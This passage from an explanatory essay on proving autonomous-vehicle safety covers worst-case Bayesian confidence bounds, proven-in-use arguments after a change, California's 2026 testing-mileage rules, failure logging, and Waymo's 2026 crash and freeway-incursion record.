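The response makes less sense as the distance grows. The same car has a 10% chance of at least one accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance by 70 million. An accident after 10 million kilometres could mean that an acceptable car was unlucky, or that a much worse one had been lucky until then. Suppose an assessor knew that the car was either exactly as good as required or ten times worse, and gave the better possibility an 80% probability. After exactly one accident in 10 million kilometres, that probability would fall to about 50%. The City method gives zero because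 its assessor does not know how bad a faulty car might be.

Koopman's approach is less strict. According to another post on his blog, one incident does not necessarily invalidate a safety case. The developer should check the whole fleet's history to see whether the incident was the one event in 100 million that the case allowed for or part of a trend. This is sensible advice, but a young fleet's history may be too short to show a trend.

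Once a fleet has driven many times 100 million kilometres, ordinary statistics can measure its accident rate. Bishop and colleagues say their method is inadequate between the first mishap and that point, and that this gap is one of the most urgent subjects for further work. They cite other studies of how confidence recovers during clean operation after a failure, but had not yet combined those results with their own. If engineers have some chance of removing the defect behind each accident or near miss, the total number of accidents over the system's life has a limit, but with machine learning, an attempted repair may make the car worse.

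For a large fleet, the number of mishaps may matter more than whether any occur. A million cars each driving 15,000 kilometres a year would have about 150 accidents annually even if they met the requirement of one per 100 million kilometres, so the chance of an accident-free year is practically zero. Bishop and colleagues think the probability of any mishap suits a public authority that wants high confidence that no harm will occur, or a manufacturer who fears that one early accident would put buyers off. A company that expects to pay compensation or recall vehicles after each accident needs to predict how many there will be, which requires extending the model. In a small trial that stops at the first mishap, the probability of any mishap and the expected number hardly differ.

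### What California's mileage thresholds support

California now requires a manufacturer to test its autonomous vehicles for a set mileage with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the rules on 28 April 2026 and summarised them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing phase takes at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* lets truck developers drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in other states. The order also calls for manufacturers' collision reports, but the mileage requirement does not state that the miles must be free of collisions.

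Suppose a developer completes 50,000 driverless miles without a mishap. A $P_p$ of 80% would then give 90% confidence of driving another 150,000 miles without one. With a $P_p$ of 67%, the same confidence would extend to only 50,000 more miles, and with a $P_p$ of 26%, to 10,000. A commercial fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover these distances in 15 days, five days and one day. For heavy trucks, completing their 500,000 miles without a mishap would support distances ten times as long.

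The threshold is also so low that it would detect only very dangerous cars. At the reported-injury rate RAND used for human drivers, an average driver has a 96% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a reported injury. A car with ten times that rate would still have a 68% chance.

Adding the miles driven with a safety driver would double the record, but the developer would also have to count the mishaps that the driver prevented. The DMV's reports may not be enough to count them. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that it has stopped requiring reports of every disengagement of the automated system because these provided little insight into safety. Developers now have to report a test driver's intervention only when it responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. They no longer have to report a precautionary takeover, even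 if it prevented a crash.

Besides mileage, the DMV requires manufacturers to submit a safety case, which must cover at least 14 areas according to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). Before it grants a deployment permit, the department must find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which Covington notes the rules do not define. One way to define it would be to set a minimum probability of no mishap over the next year. The department can also limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it, and a confidence horizon could help it choose the limit.

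In one respect, the rules fall short of the continuous updating that Koopman recommends. The DMV proposed that manufacturers submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but dropped the proposal after companies objected that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome. Manufacturers now submit the description when they apply for a permit or when the department asks for it.

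The truck rules may not last, because the Teamsters union sued the DMV over them in August 2026 (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Days later, the truck developers Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

A manufacturer that already has a deployment permit and wants to change certain operating conditions must submit an updated safety case and test for another 25,000 miles, or 250,000 with heavy trucks. If an assessor ignored the earlier record and still gave the vehicle an 80% chance of being fault-free, 25,000 safe miles would support 90% confidence that the next 75,000 would also be safe.

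## When the system or its surroundings change: proven-in-use arguments

An assessor who discards the earlier record after a change is following an established rule. *Proven in use* is the argument that a system is safe enough because it has already operated long enough without relevant failures. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, accepts this argument only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, also allows proven-in-use arguments, for example about software components that existed before the project.

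Salako and colleagues understand why others find the IEC rule too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record remains relevant, though it is hard to say how relevant. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that assessors often avoid this question by reusing the whole record or none of it.

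### What the past and the future must share

Extrapolating from a clean record requires that the system and its mix of demands stay the same, that outcomes are independent, and that every failure is recorded. Bishop and colleagues think type-Z vehicles may well stay the same, because operators of critical equipment traditionally avoid changing it. Type-A cars receive frequent updates, so the calculation applies only to the short periods between them.

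The mix of demands matters because the pfd is an average. If a share $t_i$ of all demands is of type $i$, and a demand of that type ends in a mishap with probability $q_i$, then

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_i t_i\,q_i.$$

The pfd can therefore rise even if the software doesn't change. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving as a sample of winter conditions. Suppose a car has a mishap on one dry trip in a million and on one snowy trip in 10,000. It has a 90% chance of completing 100,000 summer trips without a mishap. If a fifth of winter trips are snowy, its chance of completing 100,000 winter trips without one is only 12%.

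A small trial has this problem in any season, since a single test car cannot visit all the regions where the future fleet will drive. Traffic also changes as more self-driving cars join it. Bishop and colleagues think this may make roads less hazardous, in which case the past record would underestimate future safety.

### How good news about the old version can become bad news about the new one

If a change certainly did not reduce safety, an assessor could count the old version's driving as the new version's, and any error would be on the pessimistic side. Salako and colleagues call the old combination of system and environment A and the new one B. Since nobody is certain in practice, the assessor states a probability $\phi$ that B's pfd is no higher than A's, and wants to know how confident to be that B's pfd meets a required bound $p_r$.

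Suppose $p_r$ is $10^{-3}$. The assessor is 90% sure, for each version, that the pfd is at most $10^{-4}$, and 95% sure that B is no worse than A. Call the 90% $\theta$ and the stricter bound $\varepsilon$. Once A has handled $n_A$ demands without failure, and before B has handled any, the 2021 paper's formula for the guaranteed confidence in B becomes

$$\frac{(\phi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A}}{(\phi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A} + (1-\phi) + (\phi-\theta)(1-p_r)^{n_A}}.$$

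| Clean demands handled by A | Guaranteed confidence that B meets the requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 (prior confidence) | 90% |
| 1 | 89.5% |
| 2,200 | 92.5% |
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 30,000 | 46% |
| 50,000 | 10% |

A longer clean record for A raises confidence in B only up to about 2,200 demands. Beyond that, confidence in B falls towards zero.

The cause is the term $1-\phi$ in the denominator, which does not shrink as A's record grows. It represents a 5% probability that A never fails and that B's pfd is just above the requirement. The assessor said how likely B is to be worse than A, but not whether this depends on how good A is. The worst-case prior therefore assigns the whole 5% to the case where A is perfect. If A's pfd is $10^{-4}$, it has a 0.7% chance of handling 50,000 demands without failure, whereas a perfect A is certain to do so. A very long clean record therefore makes it more likely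 that A is perfect, and in the worst case a perfect A is paired with an inadequate B.

Similarly, the small drop after the first demand occurs because the worst-case prior also includes a 5% probability that A always fails while B is good, and one success by A rules this out.

In the paper's example, a vehicle moves from one city to another, and its fatality rate must be at most one per 100 million miles. Confidence that it meets this limit in the second city peaks after roughly 460 million fatality-free miles in the first. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience would hardly support the belief behind this result. They agree, but point out that nothing the assessor has said rules out that belief. An assessor who finds the worst case absurd should look for evidence that justifies a stronger statement.

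### Unconditional improvement

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) supply such a statement in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. *Unconditional improvement* is the belief, held with probability $\phi$, that B is no less safe than A, however safe A is. The 5% doubt then applies equally whether A is perfect, mediocre or bad, so the worst-case prior can no longer concentrate that doubt on a perfect A.

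A long clean record now helps B. It makes the assessor almost certain that A's pfd is at most $\varepsilon$, and whatever A's pfd is, there is a 95% chance that B's is no higher. As A's clean record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in B after $n_B$ clean demands of its own approaches

$$\frac{\phi\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}}{\phi\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B} + (1-\phi)(1-p_r)^{n_B}}.$$

With the same numbers as before, the assessor has 95% confidence when B starts work and 97.9% after 1,000 clean demands. Without any record from A, these figures would be 90% and 95.7%. Even an unlimited record from A adds only as much confidence as about 830 clean demands on B, because it cannot remove the doubt about the change.

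Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a regulator who required 95% confidence could, in theory, let B start without any operational testing. That decision would depend heavily on $\phi$. They prove only the limiting case, so the formula does not give the length of record A needs.

This work concerns confidence in a bound on the pfd, whereas the confidence horizon concerns the chance of future operation without failures. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, connected the two by adding evidence from before a change to a prior probability of fault-freeness. They found that the old evidence can contribute substantially, especially while experience with the new version is limited.

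### Whether retraining can justify the belief

The clearest case for unconditional improvement is adding an independent safety monitor to a system. If the monitor works as intended, B fails only on demands on which A would also have failed, whatever those demands are and however rare. Some doubt remains because additions meant to improve safety have occasionally reduced it, and Salako and colleagues would base $\phi$ on how often that has happened. They apply similar reasoning to a repair that removes a known fault.

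Replacing A with a system built by a better process does not justify the belief. Better processes usually produce better systems, but A may have been an unusually good product of the weaker process. A comparison between two kinds of system is only weak evidence about these two in particular.

Retraining a neural network is more like replacing it than adding a monitor. Retraining can change the network's behaviour on many inputs at once, so the new version may fail where the old one succeeded, even if the retraining was meant as a repair. Developers may also retrain a car's network to make the car faster or smoother, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remark that changing a system's performance does not necessarily make it safer.

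A developer could estimate the chance that retraining leaves a car at least as safe by counting how many past rounds made it worse. But retraining can improve an already excellent network only slightly and could make it much worse, so this chance is probably lowest when the old version was very safe, as a long clean record suggests it was. Counting the successes would also require measuring very small pfds before and after each update. Near misses and simulated driving could provide more data, if they track real mishaps well enough.

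A developer who wants to keep using the old evidence has a better argument if they leave the old network unchanged and add a separately verified monitor. But they then give up most of what developers hope to gain from retraining.

### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao use a change of season to illustrate the plain belief that B is no worse than A. Their hypothetical car keeps the same software and stays in the same city, but moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer. Adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, fall from 14% of all scenarios to 9%. On this basis, the assessor is 90% sure that the car is no more likely to fail in spring and summer than it was in autumn and winter.

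In Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's illustration, the required probability of failure is $10^{-3}$ per scenario, and the assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the true value is at most $10^{-4}$. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. The weather figures do not justify replacing winter scenarios with summer ones in the same way.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say the benefit of winter evidence levels off, but their calculation stops at 1,000 winter scenarios. The 2021 formula implies that confidence would peak at about 2,200 winter scenarios and then fall.

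Unconditional improvement would avoid the fall, and the weighted average above shows how one might justify it. If each type of scenario is as dangerous in summer as in winter, and summer only replaces harder types with easier ones, the pfd cannot rise, whatever its winter value was. With the study's figures, an unlimited winter record would then be equivalent to about 900 summer scenarios. But the assessor would need evidence that the scenarios engineers regard as adverse are the ones this car handles worst, because a car that copes well with rain but badly with low sun could be more dangerous in summer.

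### When one failure makes another more likely

All these calculations treat demands as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the chance of failure depend on whether the system failed on the previous demand. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system's pfd is at most $10^{-5}$ and wants confidence that it is at most $10^{-4}$. A growing failure-free record brings this confidence steadily closer to 100% if the demands are independent. But if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation, which makes failures cluster, the guaranteed confidence rises at first and eventually falls.

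In the worst case, the correlation is perfect, so the system handles either every demand correctly or none. With a pfd just above $10^{-4}$, it has a 99.99% chance of a clean record of any length. A good system with independent failures and a pfd of $10^{-5}$ has only a 0.005% chance of handling a million demands without failure. A long enough clean record is therefore more likely under the pessimistic explanation. In practice, such a record may arise because the tests were all easy or the procedure for checking results missed failures.

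The possibility of fault-freeness protects against this effect, because further success cannot count against a system that never fails. If the assessor gives probability $P_p$ to fault-freeness and probability $r$ to positive correlation, the guaranteed confidence rises towards

$$\frac{P_p}{P_p + (1-p_r)\,r}.$$

If $P_p$ is 70% and $r$ is 10%, the limit is 87.5%. More demands without a failure cannot raise it, because they cannot show whether the system is fault-free or perfectly correlated.

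Salako and Zhao consider this protection plausible for a simple nuclear protection system, but they do not expect autonomous vehicle software to be fault-free. A very small but nonzero pfd helps only while the record is short enough that a system with that pfd would probably not have failed.

A few failures can make high confidence possible again, because a record with both failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. The assessor may still need an enormous number of further successes to reach it.

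### What a failure log leaves out

A clean record is useful only if somebody would have noticed and recorded any mishap. One omitted mishap would invalidate the result of Bishop and colleagues' calculation.

Even a log that counts every failure can mislead if it does not record whether a safety monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm, which is the case Salako and Muhammad study. The missing detail makes no difference until the first failure, after which it can matter enormously.

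In one of their examples, an assessor has reached 95% confidence after about 900 billion failure-free decisions, and then the monitor fails once. If the log records the type of failure, the assessor may need about 10 trillion more failure-free decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the log omits the type, the calculated number is roughly a thousandth of that, which is far too optimistic.

The difference arises because a good monitor might make one kind of error far less often than the other. Suppose a good monitor's rare errors would almost all be false alarms. A missed danger is then strong evidence that this monitor is a bad one, but an assessor who knows only that it failed, and not how, cannot draw that conclusion. If, as far as the assessor knows, a good monitor might never miss a danger, then no amount of later operation without failures can restore the confidence lost after a miss.

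Finding the type of failure can be difficult too. When a monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Engineers have to simulate it, and the result depends on how they model the other road users.

### Waymo's record in 2026

The American robotaxi company Waymo has far more driving data than the small trials for which Bishop and colleagues designed their method. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) puts the reduction at 841 crashes. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, where comparable human drivers would have had about 1,025.

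If the crashes were independent, 185 of them would be enough to estimate the average rate to within about 15% either way. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At the 2022 American fatality rate, human drivers would have had only three or four deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison of death rates.

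The injury figures include crashes that other drivers caused, so they are not counts of mishaps in the City group's sense. They also average over many software versions and kinds of road. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six recalls, including some over flooded roads, stopped school buses, and low-speed collisions with gates and utility poles. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for an expansion that changes both the system and its surroundings, adding a new vehicle, the Ojai, and enlarging the service area.

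An average can hide large differences, as Waymo's freeway driving shows. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways only in November 2025 and later allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. It stopped freeway driving in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and resumed in late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

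Between those dates, the company recalled 3,871 driving systems, according to NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incursions to software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

On 5 November, three more Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents at the Route 101 closure had involved no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

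An assessor who counts only injury crashes would find nothing wrong in the November record, but one who also counts near misses would have to decide whether three cars at one closure count as three failures or one. All three met the same obstacle, so it would be a mistake to treat their errors as independent.

The total number of construction zones is no better a guide, because it does not separate city streets from freeways, where a car can enter a work area at much higher speed. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports Waymo's statement that its cars pass through more than 10,000 construction zones a day. Even dozens of incursions a year would be a tiny fraction of that total.

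Removing a known fault is a standard reason to believe that a new version is no worse than the old one. The incursions in November do not show that the recall made the cars worse, and the new software may have been better. But knowing that the new version is no worse gives little assurance when cars running the old one had already driven into closed freeways. The 2021 and 2022 results also assume that the old version had a clean record, and Salako and colleagues left the case of an old version that had failed to later work.

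Waymo's accident statistics support the claim that its fleet had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads and with the software versions it used. To claim the same for the next software release, for the Ojai in a new city or for freeways, the company needs an argument about the change or enough separate data. Suppose freeways made up 5% of the miles and had three times the crash rate of other roads. The fleet's average crash rate would be only 10% higher than if freeways were as safe as other roads, and 185 crashes are too few to detect that difference reliably.
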